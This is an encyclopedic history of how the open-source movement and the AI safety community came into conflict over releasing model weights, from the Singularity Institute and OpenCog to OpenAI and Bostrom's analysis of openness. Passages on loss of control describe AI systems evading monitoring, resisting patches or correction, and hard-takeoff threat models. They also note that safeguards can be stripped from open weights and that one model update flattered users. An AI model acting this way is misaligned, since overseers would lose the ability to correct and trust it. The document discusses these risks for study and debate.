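# How the open-source movement and the AI safety community came into conflict

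## The two movements and what they mean by openness

The open-source movement is a loose alliance of programmers, writers, librarians and campaigners who believe that anyone should be able to use, study, change and share software, along with much other knowledge. The AI safety community consists of researchers and campaigners who fear that people will use advanced AI to do catastrophic harm or will lose control of it. The two shared members, projects and ideals until about 2010. They have since fought over model releases, licences and laws, and most of those fights are about whether the developer of a powerful AI model should let the public download it. Much of the open-source movement sees this as the normal way to share software, while many safety researchers see it as irreversible.

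### Free software, open source and open knowledge

The oldest branch of the movement is free software. Richard Stallman, an American programmer, started it in the 1980s with GNU, an operating system that users could copy and alter. "Free" refers to liberty, and a free program may cost money. The GNU Project lists four freedoms: to run the program, to study and change its source code, to redistribute exact copies, and to distribute modified versions. Source code is the text a programmer writes, which is then translated into instructions for a processor. Someone with only the translated version can run the program but will struggle to see how it works or to repair it. Stallman wrote a licence, the GNU General Public License, to secure these freedoms in law. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* credits the licence and the movement behind it with the success of Linux, the operating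 system on all of the world's top 500 supercomputers.

The term "open source" is younger, and it came from an organisation that was already thinking about the long-term safety of AI. According to Foresight Institute's *1998*, the institute, a Californian nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology and AI, was holding weekly meetings on computer security in late 1997. Its staff had concluded that neither technology would be safe in the long run without secure and reliable software, and freely shareable source code looked like a promising way to get it. But newcomers kept thinking "free" referred to price, so Christine Peterson, the institute's co-founder, settled on "open source" instead. On 5 February 1998 a colleague used the phrase in a planning meeting to see whether it would catch on, and within minutes someone else had used it too. This account comes from Foresight's own anniversary piece,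 which may have made the motive seem clearer than it was.

The Open Source Initiative, founded the same year, maintains the definition of the term, which sets ten criteria for a licence. The licence must allow free redistribution and modified versions, and the program must come with source code in the form a programmer would prefer to work on. Two other criteria matter a great deal for AI. Clause 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and clause 6 forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour. A licence that bars weapons makers therefore fails, as does one that bars the author's competitors. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives reasons that are mostly about participation and trade. The rules are meant to attract the widest range of contributors and to stop "license traps" that keep businesses out. On export controls, the notes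 let a licence remind users of the law but not write the restriction into its own terms, so the definition leaves governments to police harmful uses.

Free software and open source cover nearly the same programs but rest on different values, as the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* stresses. Stallman's followers defend the four freedoms as users' rights, while open-source advocates more often defend sharing as a way to produce better software. The difference matters when someone claims that a release is dangerous, because evidence of harm can weaken the practical argument for sharing much more easily than it can weaken a claim about users' rights.

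The open knowledge movement applies the same ideals beyond software. Creative Commons offers standard licences that writers and artists can use to let others reuse their work. Wikipedia lets anyone edit and copy its articles, and open-access campaigners want scholarly papers to be free to read. This branch has accepted more restrictions on reuse than the open-source movement. Some Creative Commons licences forbid commercial use, a restriction that the Open Source Definition does not allow.

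Aaron Swartz, a programmer who died in January 2013 aged 26, shows how close the open movement once was to the community that fed AI safety. He helped launch Creative Commons and worked on the Open Library, according to the digital-rights group EFF. When he died, he faced 13 felony charges for downloading millions of journal articles, according to the Center for Global Development's *Development and the Death of Aaron Swartz* (2013). He also volunteered for GiveWell, a charity evaluator at the centre of early effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Within a week of his first phone call with GiveWell's staff in 2011, he told them he meant to leave the organisation money in his will. GiveWell's memorial adds that in his last year he was less interested in access to information than in monetary policy or climate change, which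 he had concluded were more important. His connection to effective altruism was through charity and its way of choosing causes, and did not involve AI.

### Many reviewers, and the quarrel over publishing flaws

Open-source programmers have long claimed that openness makes software safer. If thousands of people can read the code, some will notice mistakes, and some of those will send in fixes. In October 2000 a committee advising the US president on information technology endorsed a version of this argument. It wrote that developers with access to source code can examine it for hidden trap doors, and that having more programmers look for bugs leaves fewer bugs for attackers to exploit. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who co-chaired the committee and then ran IBM's Linux programme, quoted its findings when Meta began sharing its language models. He wrote in *Are Open AI Models Safe?* (2023) that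 doubts about the safety of open AI felt like "revisiting settled questions". The committee itself had been more cautious, writing that open source "may offer potential security advantages".

The extent of those advantages depends on whether reviewers can understand what they read and whether repairs reach the people who run the program.

An older dispute among security researchers centred on the second condition. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software can publish it at once, tell only the manufacturer, or keep quiet. Supporters of immediate publication, or "full disclosure", complained that companies left private reports unaddressed for months and acted only under public pressure. Their opponents replied that publication showed attackers how to exploit the flaw before users had any defence. Many on both sides came to accept a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the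 finder tells the manufacturer first, allows a fixed period for a repair, and then publishes. The compromise works because the manufacturer can usually produce a patch, and publishing the flaw helps defenders more once a patch exists, even though some users never install it.

### The AI safety community and information hazards

AI safety also grew partly out of the 1990s internet. Transhumanists, people interested in using technology to overcome human limits, gathered on a mailing list called Extropians. Its members included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who later did much to found the study of AI risk, and Eric Drexler, the other co-founder of Foresight. Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, was also a member, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. In the memoir *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, one participant recalls finding the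 list in the late 1990s, probably through a link on Slashdot, a news site popular with open-source programmers. Yudkowsky then started a breakaway list for discussing the most extreme future technologies, and the memoir traces a path from that list to the forum LessWrong and to AI safety.

Academic papers describe similar origins. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the field's ideas to the work of Yudkowsky and Bostrom on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or to its whole future). *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* adds effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great moral weight. It describes a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. It also notes that the community received a large amount of money in 2022 from the cryptocurrency billionaire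 Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange went bankrupt the same year.

The AI safety community borrowed terms from Bostrom for questioning whether publication is always good. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either does harm or enables someone to do it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea of building a bomb from a fission reaction, and a demonstration that something is possible may be enough to start others working on it. Drawing attention to facts already in print can also increase risk, because a public warning shortens an adversary's long search for the most effective way to do harm.

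Bostrom starts from the common presumption in favour of knowledge and does not weigh the harms against the benefits, so his argument is not a case for secrecy. He also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because adversaries can infer from an attempt to hide an idea that it is worth having. The concept also creates a problem for safety researchers, since a detailed account of what a new AI model could do in the wrong hands is itself an attention hazard. It extends the dispute over software flaws to cases where no patch is coming. A manufacturer can repair a program after someone publishes its weakness, but nobody can fix human susceptibility to a virus on a 90-day timetable.

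Outsiders often confuse AI safety with AI ethics, a separate field. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), ethics researchers have prioritised fairness, accountability, transparency and the immediate social effects of algorithms, while safety researchers have emphasised technical guarantees and long-term existential risk. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score how far each of 3,555 papers, about half from each field, engaged with the other field's concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. That figure shows separation more than hostility, since it includes papers that never mention the other field, and only 32 papers were openly confrontational.

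The two fields share some concerns, including transparency and reproducibility, which are reasons to publish. Ethics researchers also study documented abuses that downloadable models have made easier. They have therefore argued both for and against openness, often taking a different side from safety researchers.

### What it means to release a model's weights

A language model consists of a fairly short program and an enormous collection of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model's outputs fit the training data better. To answer a question, the program turns the words into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of calculations. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without asking anyone's permission.

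*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places the ways of sharing a model on a scale. At one end, only the developer can use the model. Further along, outsiders can query it through an app or their own software, and sometimes fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples) through the developer's service. All of these models are closed, because the weights stay with the developer or a licensed host. If anyone can download the weights, the model is open-weight. At the far end, a few developers also publish the training data and code and place no restrictions on use. Only this last group clearly resembles open-source software, though companies use the label much more freely. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative issued a separate Open Source AI Definition to settle what the label means.

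The argument from many reviewers is weaker for weights than for source code. A programmer can read a line of code, see what it is for and correct it, but a single weight has no such meaning on its own, and researchers can so far trace only part of a model's behaviour to its weights. Outsiders can still test an open-weight model extensively. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) counts this as an advantage over closed models, whose makers decide who may test them and what becomes public. But testers who find a fault often cannot say where it came from. The paper gives the example of a model that overuses the word "delve", perhaps because its training text contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, which outsiders cannot check without the training data.

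A model released only as weights is also harder to repair than open-source software. Contributors to an open-source project can send in corrections to be merged into the next version, or develop their own version of the project. People who have only a model's weights can adjust the model but cannot rebuild it, which Nobel and colleagues compare to being unable to work out a cake's exact recipe from the cake. Publishing the data and code would partly solve this, but training a leading model would still cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

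That expense is also the best argument for releasing weights. A university or small company that could not afford to train such a model can download one, adapt it to a neglected language or to medical note-taking, and keep sensitive records on its own machines. Safety researchers benefit too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, let independent researchers study a system close to the frontier.

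But releasing a model's weights is permanent. Casper and colleagues compare two decisions by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. Later that year it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded more than three million times a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have made them switch. Websites that host models can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a serious obstacle for casual users, but this doesn't remove copies people have already made.

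Published source code is as hard to recall as published model weights, and free-software advocates have never objected to that. The GNU Project's case for users' freedom starts from the fact that software is much easier to copy and change than a chair or a sandwich. For some models, safety researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact, because a developer who finds a danger after release cannot withdraw the model, see who is using it or cut anyone off. Safeguards built into a model offer limited reassurance, since people who have the weights can remove the safeguards with further training.

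### Misuse and loss of control

Two fears lie behind the safety community's caution. One is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model for fraud, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people cannot regain control of it. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, separate from misuse.

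Openness makes misuse harder to prevent. The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, refuse them and ban the customer, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do this when people run the model themselves. Some of the harm is already occurring. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For graver dangers such as biological weapons, much depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow.

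The effect of openness on loss of control is harder to predict. A company could lose control of a model it never released, and secrecy would shut out independent researchers who might have spotted the problem. But if a released model turns out to have a dangerous tendency, such as evading monitoring, everyone who builds on it inherits the fault, and no one can shut down every copy. A researcher who worries mainly about misuse therefore has a fairly consistent reason to want the most capable models closed, while one who worries mainly about loss of control may want outsiders to study the weights and still fear their general release.

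Open-source advocates fear that a few companies or governments will end up controlling a technology everyone depends on, and safety researchers do not dismiss this concern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. It treats the release of weights as a decision to make model by model, because releasing some models could enable acute misuse even with safeguards, while keeping others closed could hold back open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

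## Open-source plans at the Singularity Institute, 1999–2010

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, one of the first organisations to work on making advanced AI safe, grew out of a plan to build that AI as open-source software. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. Its stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Over the next ten years it helped fund an open-source AI project, while Yudkowsky and many of his readers came to think that such projects could lead to human extinction.

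### An AI built like Linux

Before the Institute was founded, Yudkowsky (1999) described in *The Plan to Singularity* how a small group of enthusiasts could bring about the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. They would write a "seed AI", a program less capable than a person at first but able to redesign itself, then use its improved abilities to do so again. He wanted the Singularity by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race and hoped a superhuman AI would arrive in time to prevent that.

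Yudkowsky did not believe that one team could write a mind. He expected a project with realistic funding to spend all its money on a few simple algorithms and the tools to write them. He therefore wanted volunteers to develop the core of the system, which he named Aicore, as they had developed Linux and the web server Apache. "Open source acts as a force multiplier", he wrote. He argued that a brilliant enough idea would attract more programmers to an open project, whereas every brilliant idea added to the work of a closed one. He also expected volunteers to do much of the testing and some to contribute better designs.

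Aicore would supply general reasoning but little knowledge of any particular subject. Companies and volunteers would add modules for fields such as cash-flow analysis or software debugging, and the companies could sell theirs. Yudkowsky compared this to the web, where a few shared protocols carry content that other people write. He also sketched a licence to stop anyone from monopolising the results. A firm that built a module on Aicore could keep its code secret, but it could not enforce a patent on the module against open-source versions of Aicore.

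He wrote that the founders of such a project would have a great deal of influence, but that this "should not be confused with control". If the Institute tried to steer Aicore by force, for instance by adding clauses to the licence, other programmers could copy the code and continue without the Institute. He saw this lack of control as a problem of keeping the project on course, rather than as the safety risk that many researchers now consider it.

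Even in this plan, the Institute would take the last step in private, renting the best available supercomputer to run the seed AI once it was ready, because publicity might bring protests or crippling laws. If a government banned AI research, the project should be ready to move abroad or continue anonymously.

### Why the Institute dropped the plan

By September 2000 Yudkowsky had marked much of the plan obsolete. He added a note that the Institute "does not currently plan to develop via an open-source method" and that a private research team would design the seed AI. He explained that he now understood the problem better and that solving it might take fewer resources than he had thought. Nothing in the note suggests that he had come to see openness as dangerous, and he wrote that the old strategy would still be "a valid fallback plan" if the problem proved harder than expected.

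The following July, a correspondent asked why the Institute had no project on SourceForge, a site where programmers shared code, and whether opening up some of the work would be bad. In *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave three practical reasons against open-sourcing the AI itself. Open source works best when people already understand what they are building, as with Linux, which was not the first program of its kind. Volunteers want running code that does something interesting, which an AI might not do for a long time. The early stages would also need a very tightly knit team. He wrote that he had learned this from Eric S. Raymond, the open-source advocate whose essays he had cited in favour of the original plan. In a follow-up message he allowed for part-time volunteers, but inside "a closed-source project".

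He was still willing to share tools. Later that month the Institute launched Flare, an open-source programming language. In *Fwd: flare announcement*, Yudkowsky (2001) named Dmitriy Myshkin as its leader. Flare was meant to store programs and data in one format that both people and software could easily annotate. Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would eventually need such code to improve itself. The Institute cancelled the project in 2003.

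The moment when danger became a reason for secrecy is harder to date. Timelines dates Yudkowsky's realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. This matters for openness because someone who expects any superintelligence to behave well has little reason to care who finishes one first. But the realisation did not immediately turn him against open source. In February 2002, an enthusiast wanted everyone to choose open-source software as a defence against a runaway AI, and Yudkowsky (2002) replied that open-source security is "hot stuff when you're competing with other humans" but might make little difference to an AI. He doubted that openness would protect anyone, but that is different from thinking it a threat.

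Other people on the mailing lists were already arguing about open-source AI. A message from Arctic Fox (2001) mentions recent discussions of an open-source seed AI on SL4, the list where Yudkowsky and others debated superintelligence. In an undated Extropians thread, *Is this safe/prudent?*, one contributor reasoned that if brains or luck were enough to build a seed AI, spreading that view would make sense only for someone who wanted anti-terror raids on AI developers. In that case, the contributor thought, anyone confident of building a safe one had better work in secret. The safety case for secrecy may therefore have circulated on the lists well before the Institute put any of it in a newsletter, as it had by February 2008.

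### OpenCog, and Hibbard's case for open AI

The Institute and Novamente, a company run by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, gave seed funding to another open-source project, OpenCog. It was a shared framework for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Novamente also donated code and designs from its previous seven years of work. Goertzel had become the Institute's Director of Research in 2007. The Singularity Institute's *February 2008 Update* (2008) introduced David Hart, its Director of Open Source Projects, who managed OpenCog with Goertzel. It also introduced two programmers, Joel Pitt and Gustavo Gama, who would help prepare the first release.

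Google paid 11 students to work on OpenCog and a sister project in biology that summer, through its Summer of Code program. One student sped up OpenCog's English parser with a new algorithm for finding the best reading of a sentence, according to Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008). Another moved a probabilistic reasoning system from a proprietary codebase into OpenCog's open-source one.

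In the newsletter, the Institute's staff wrote that they expected OpenCog's early versions to fall "extremely short of AGI", so the deeper ethical questions would become practical only later. They conceded that there were "obvious risks associated with the open source approach" as the system became more intelligent, but did not list them.

The staff also mentioned an opposing view, which Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin was about to present at the first AGI conference. In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard (2008) argued that the people who design a superhuman AI act for all of humanity, whether they like it or not, much as officials act for voters, and will face an intense temptation to serve themselves. He said that publishing the design would let everyone else check them for corruption.

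Open-source development would also let many people search for errors. Yudkowsky hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would stay friendly however much it changed itself. Hibbard thought this impossible, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world, and nobody can prove what it will achieve there. He thought the next best protection was to have as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws. Even if a proof existed, outsiders would need to check it and confirm that the program met its conditions.

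Hibbard acknowledged that open designs might help malicious or incompetent people to build harmful AI. He answered that benign and competent people would have to outcompete them, and that "good guy" AIs would have to stop the bad ones. He expected democratic governments to prevail because they controlled the most resources, and because years or even decades might pass between the first human-level AI and an explosive increase in its intelligence. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear and biological weapons, arguing that an elite that uses such weapons destroys productive capacity and loses legitimacy, while an elite that uses AI selfishly only becomes more powerful.

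That is a good reason to fear a monopoly on AI, but it does not show that the defenders would stop every attacker. The larger weakness is that if an AI could go from human level to overwhelming power in a few weeks, governments would have no time to use their greater resources, and a published design would increase the number of people who might get there first. Hibbard's *SIAI critique* records that Goertzel suggested as early as 2003, when Hibbard was arguing with the Institute about regulation, that the speed of the change was a key point of disagreement between them. The quarrel did not end Hibbard's relationship with the Institute. On his website, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he lists the Institute's 2012 prize for the best AGI safety paper and his appointment as its research associate that December.

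### Eurisko's missing source code

Yudkowsky's change of mind is easiest to see in two remarks about Eurisko, a program that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. Eurisko improved its own rules of thumb. It reportedly won a wargame championship and designed good integrated circuits, but Lenat never released the code. In his 1999 plan, Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI and wrote that if only the code were available, "there'd be a thousand programmers playing with it right now".

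In 2009 a member of the forum LessWrong suggested writing an open-source version of Lenat's program Eurisko. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* made the usual scientific case for openness, that nobody could be sure Lenat's results were real because nobody had reproduced them. Yudkowsky answered, "I'm glad the source code isn't published", and added that reimplementing it would be no service to the human species. He explained that a friendly AI had to modify itself precisely, which required a precise theory of intelligence, whereas Eurisko threw together whatever worked. He considered Eurisko a first step on a path that "leads to shattered planets", though he did not think the program itself was close to dangerous.

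Some readers found this absurd. One pointed to a paper from a leading machine-learning conference in 2005, in which the AI controlled a simulated monkey in a playroom on a five-by-five grid. Another accused Yudkowsky of "security by obscurity", the discredited practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works, and later argued that the good guys should know as much as the bad guys. A reader on the other side replied that any progress towards AGI without matching progress on making it friendly was a step backwards, even if AGI was a century away. Anyone who accepts that has a reason to withhold even modest advances, and would find little comfort in the Institute's assurance that OpenCog was still far from AGI.

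### The "Scary Idea"

The Institute was losing interest in OpenCog, and its relationship with the project weakened after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as leader in 2009. Goertzel gave up the title of Director of Research in 2010 but stayed on as an adviser. That autumn, a post about his AI work drew hostile comments, including some from people who hoped OpenCog would fail so that it would not kill everyone.

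In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) named the belief behind those comments. The Scary Idea was that anyone who built advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably cause human extinction. Goertzel accepted that AGI might cause extinction but saw no good reason to think it likely. He found no clear written argument for the idea, so he put one together from four premises he had often heard from people around the Institute. Readers argued over the premises on LessWrong, in a thread named after his post.

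One premise was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. Goertzel thought this plausible but wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. A defender of the Institute's view replied that possible minds include every combination of intelligence and empathy. Another defender pointed out that human psychopaths seem to function well enough without empathy.

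The next point was that human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon stop respecting them. Goertzel replied that human values have always changed, already take many forms, and seem fairly robust. One commenter said this missed the main difficulty, getting roughly human values into a machine in the first place, which most AGI programmers underestimated.

Goertzel also considered a "hard takeoff", in which an AI past a certain level improves itself so quickly that people have little hope of stopping it. He thought this possible but very unlikely until a system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. A commenter in the Eurisko thread had already given a reason to doubt gradual progress. Human brains are very similar to those of great apes, yet humans are far more effective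 in the world, so a small change in an AI's design might also produce a large jump.

The last premise was that a hard takeoff would probably end badly unless it started from a provably friendly design. Goertzel thought nobody could yet estimate how likely this was, because it depended on features of AGI that only experiments would reveal. The best reply drew on ordinary programming, where even accounting software has bugs in whatever its makers have not tested. A self-improving AI would have to be right the first time anyone ran it, and its makers could not count on it to repair its own faults, since it might disagree with them about what was a fault.

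Goertzel also doubted that anyone could produce the proof of safety. It would rest on a theory of physics that scientists might later revise, and nobody knew how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal. One LessWrong commenter agreed that a complete proof was not feasible and might contain as many bugs as the program. The commenter still wanted researchers to push in that direction, and objected that they currently "publish everything and take no safety precautions whatsoever". The commenter then imagined that the makers of an early AGI published its source code or let someone steal it. At each round of self-improvement, its owners would have to choose between speed and careful checking. If many groups had the code, the group that checked least would move fastest.

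Goertzel wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. They would use the results to develop a theory of both. Humanity could then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, to pause, or to build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over other technologies. He wanted all of this to happen "carefully and openly". He also saw harm in delay, because AGI could help to cure diseases that kill people every day.

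Much of today's safety research follows that pattern by testing real models. But Goertzel admitted in the post that he was "a lot more worried about nasty humans taking early-stage AGIs" than about a hard takeoff. This worry counts against openness, because free access to early systems makes them easier to take. He wrote that people must protect against the risk as necessary, but didn't say how an open project could do so. One LessWrong reader asked whether this was really different from the Scary Idea.

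Some critics of secrecy did not share Goertzel's optimism about open development. One sceptic in the thread thought it unlikely that a provably friendly design could restrain a sudden takeoff, and even less likely that such a design would come from a small team working in secret to avoid helping reckless rivals. In 2010 neither side could test its claims, since no system was close to having the abilities in dispute. The two camps kept talking. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with a list of points on which the Institute's new executive director and its former research director agreed, including that humanity was on a risky course.

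### Unpublished by default

The Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, and that year it turned from public outreach towards mathematical research on friendly AI. In November 2018, three years after OpenAI's founders had promised to share their research, MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that it would keep new results inside the organisation unless it decided to release them.

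Yudkowsky had originally planned to give away the core of an AI, but MIRI was now withholding research aimed at "deconfusion", that is, making basic questions about advanced AI clear enough to reason about. Work that makes intelligence easier to understand may also make it easier to build, so even a safety institute can have a reason to keep its results to itself. But outsiders cannot check work that is kept secret, which was Hibbard's objection to secrecy ten years earlier. MIRI did still publish some work. Its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), which told readers about the new policy, also pointed them to new posts on decision theory and AI alignment.

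## OpenAI's retreat from openness, 2015–2019

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose founders wanted to spread advanced AI widely, so that no single company could control it. In February 2019 its staff held back their best language model because they thought people might misuse it. Between those dates the founders had read the safety community's case against openness and discovered how much money their research would need. Both pushed OpenAI towards secrecy, and its leaders' explanations do not always make clear which mattered more.

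### The founding promise

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a nonprofit through which the technology "belongs to the world", according to the court records reproduced in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation. Eleven years later he told a jury that he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and had settled on "An open-source nonprofit", according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*.

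OpenAI (2015) promised less than that in its public announcement. It described AI as an extension of individual human wills, to be distributed broadly and evenly "in the spirit of liberty". It said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents. The announcement does not contain the words "open source". The founders also wrote that it was hard to fathom how much damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly".

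The announcement may at first have contained a stronger reservation. Conn (2015) reposted it the same day in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In that copy, the founders want AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". A blogger quoted the shorter wording six days later, so any edit probably came within the first week, long before the founders fell out.

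The founders went further in interviews. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes the journalist Steven Levy asking Altman whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone". When Levy asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil, Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that "many, many AIs" would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of one overwhelmingly powerful AI with nothing to counteract it. Bill Hibbard had also argued in 2008 that openness would guard against concentrated power, but he mainly wanted outsiders to inspect the design of a superhuman AI, whereas Altman and Musk wanted them to have their own AIs.

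### "Should AI Be Open?"

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex had many readers in the AI safety community, answered the founders with a parable. In the 1920s, worried elites notice that one country could monopolise atomic weapons by controlling uranium. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from Model T parts, although a small mistake in building it will blow up a hemisphere. Pleased to have prevented a monopoly, they post the instructions to every household.

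Alexander thought that Levy and Altman, in asking who would "use" a superhuman AI, had both assumed that someone could control it. He considered building a controllable AI the harder task. He replaced Dr. Evil with a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Because testing takes time, Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most capable researchers understand the danger and join the careful side, giving it a lead. But if Dr. Good's team publishes what it knows, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch on the AI while Dr. Good is still testing.

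How much this matters depends on the speed of progress. Alexander gave reasons to expect a hard takeoff, the sudden jump in ability that Ben Goertzel and the Singularity Institute had disagreed about. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from horned cattle to hominids with spears, he wrote, but only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He suspected that human intelligence came from a few simple changes, such as a bigger brain. If so, AI researchers might need only the basic principles of a cow-level mind. They could then reach human level by simulating more neurons, and superhuman level by increasing the number tenfold.

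It also depends on how hard such a machine is to control. Programs follow their code as written, which often differs from what the programmers meant. Alexander's example was Google Maps, which after years of refinement still occasionally directed drivers over a cliff. Google could patch the error, but a system smarter than its makers might resist the patch. Tests on an AI as intelligent as a cow might also reveal little about how its superhuman successor would behave.

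Alexander accepted that if progress was slow and control easy, openness would stop anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI, but he did not think this benefit was worth the risk. He pointed out that Microsoft had once seemed unassailable until Apple and Google overtook it, and that governments tend to break up companies that grow too strong. He thought even a world run by Google would be far less bad than human extinction. This is the least supported part of the essay, because he did not estimate how likely either outcome was, and a government cannot easily break up a company whose AI has become more powerful than the government. He replied to that objection that anything so sudden would be a hard takeoff, in which OpenAI's plan would fail anyway.

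In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written in August 2026, Alexander explained what he and other early critics had got wrong. They "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet", and they had imagined AI as a set of algorithms that could simply leak. Anyone with the algorithms could then have become a leading laboratory. In practice the people who download a model can use it, but Alexander now thinks they cannot improve on it, since that would take computing power they do not have. (They can fine-tune it, which may change its behaviour a great deal without making it the equal of the next leading model.)

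Alexander's 2015 essay predicted that larger systems would be more intelligent, but it mistakenly treated making a system ten times larger as a simple code change, when it can require a data centre. Hibbard noticed this at once. In his reply, *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016), he argued that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. He hoped that public opinion would turn against secret projects of that size.

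The cost of computing keeps most Dr. Amorals out of the race, but not a careless company that already owns the hardware, and such a company gains the most from a rival's published methods. AI also improved over several years and many releases, rather than leaping from the level of an animal to superhuman ability in a month, so researchers could test successive models. But that record is not enough to predict how fast progress will be once AI does most of the research. Alexander has also come to give misuse more weight. In 2015 he joked that if Dr. Evil managed to use a superintelligent AI, people should "cry tears of joy", because at least someone would be in control of it. By 2026 he found misuse the more troubling risk of open weights, though he was neutral about banning them.

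### Bostrom on short-term gains and long-term races

Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had supplied much of Alexander's argument, examined the question in more detail and more dispassionately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He distinguished openness about source code, science and data from openness about safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A laboratory can choose a different policy for each. He used "openness" without qualification to mean releasing all source code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas freely.

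He expected openness to do good over the next few years. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so sharing it lets more people benefit. A law or custom that forced every company to share might reduce investment by making it harder for companies to profit from their discoveries. A single laboratory that chose to share would mostly avoid that problem, although a charitable project might still discourage private research by competing with it. Openness also served a laboratory's own interests by helping it recruit talented young researchers, who prefer employers that let them publish and build their reputations.

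He divided the long-term difficulty into two problems. The control problem is how to design an AI that does what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who have such an AI to use it for the common good. He thought openness would probably make AI arrive somewhat sooner. People alive today might gain from that, since almost 1% of them die each year and a superintelligence might save many. But it would also leave less time for safety research, which openness would speed up less because safety researchers already share most of their work.

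Bostrom thought these effects were small compared with the effect on competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. He imagined a team whose AI is finished except for six months of work on its controls. The team could pause to do that work if it had a long lead, but with many close rivals, it would lose the lead by pausing. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will proceed without adequate safeguards. Competition would also put a team at a disadvantage if its safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

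Bostrom also examined Altman's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. He replied that having many AIs does not ensure that any will serve human interests, just as competition among modern humans did little for the other hominid species. He also argued that if developers all build on the same published code, their AIs may share a flaw, and that good actors cannot always contain bad ones. If biotechnology made it cheap to engineer a destructive microbe and very expensive to defend against it, each additional group with the technology would make a disaster more likely, even if most groups were benign.

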